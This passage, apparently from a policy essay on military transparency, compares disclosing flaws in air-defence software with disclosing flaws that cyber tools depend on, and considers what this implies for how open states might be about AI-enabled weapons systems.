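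The two cases differ in who can repair the weakness. When an army reveals a flaw in its own air-defence software, attackers can exploit the flaw until the army fixes it. The army can then publish the old test results with little risk, which would show its neighbours that it finds and corrects mistakes. If it instead reveals the flaw that its cyber tool depends on, the intended victim fixes the flaw and the army loses the tool. Even after that, publishing old results would be awkward, because they might help foreign companies discover past break-ins.

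Another difference is that the army wants the neighbour's airliners to stay out of the battery's way, so both sides gain if the pilots know how it behaves. The cyber tool's owner has no harmless passers-by to keep away. The lack of technical detail in the cyber measures is therefore weak evidence of what states might accept for air defences, uncrewed patrol boats and other systems that innocent traffic has to pass. It is stronger evidence for AI that carries out cyberattacks, and for AI that finds targets deep in another country's territory, because that country would use any detail to hide them.
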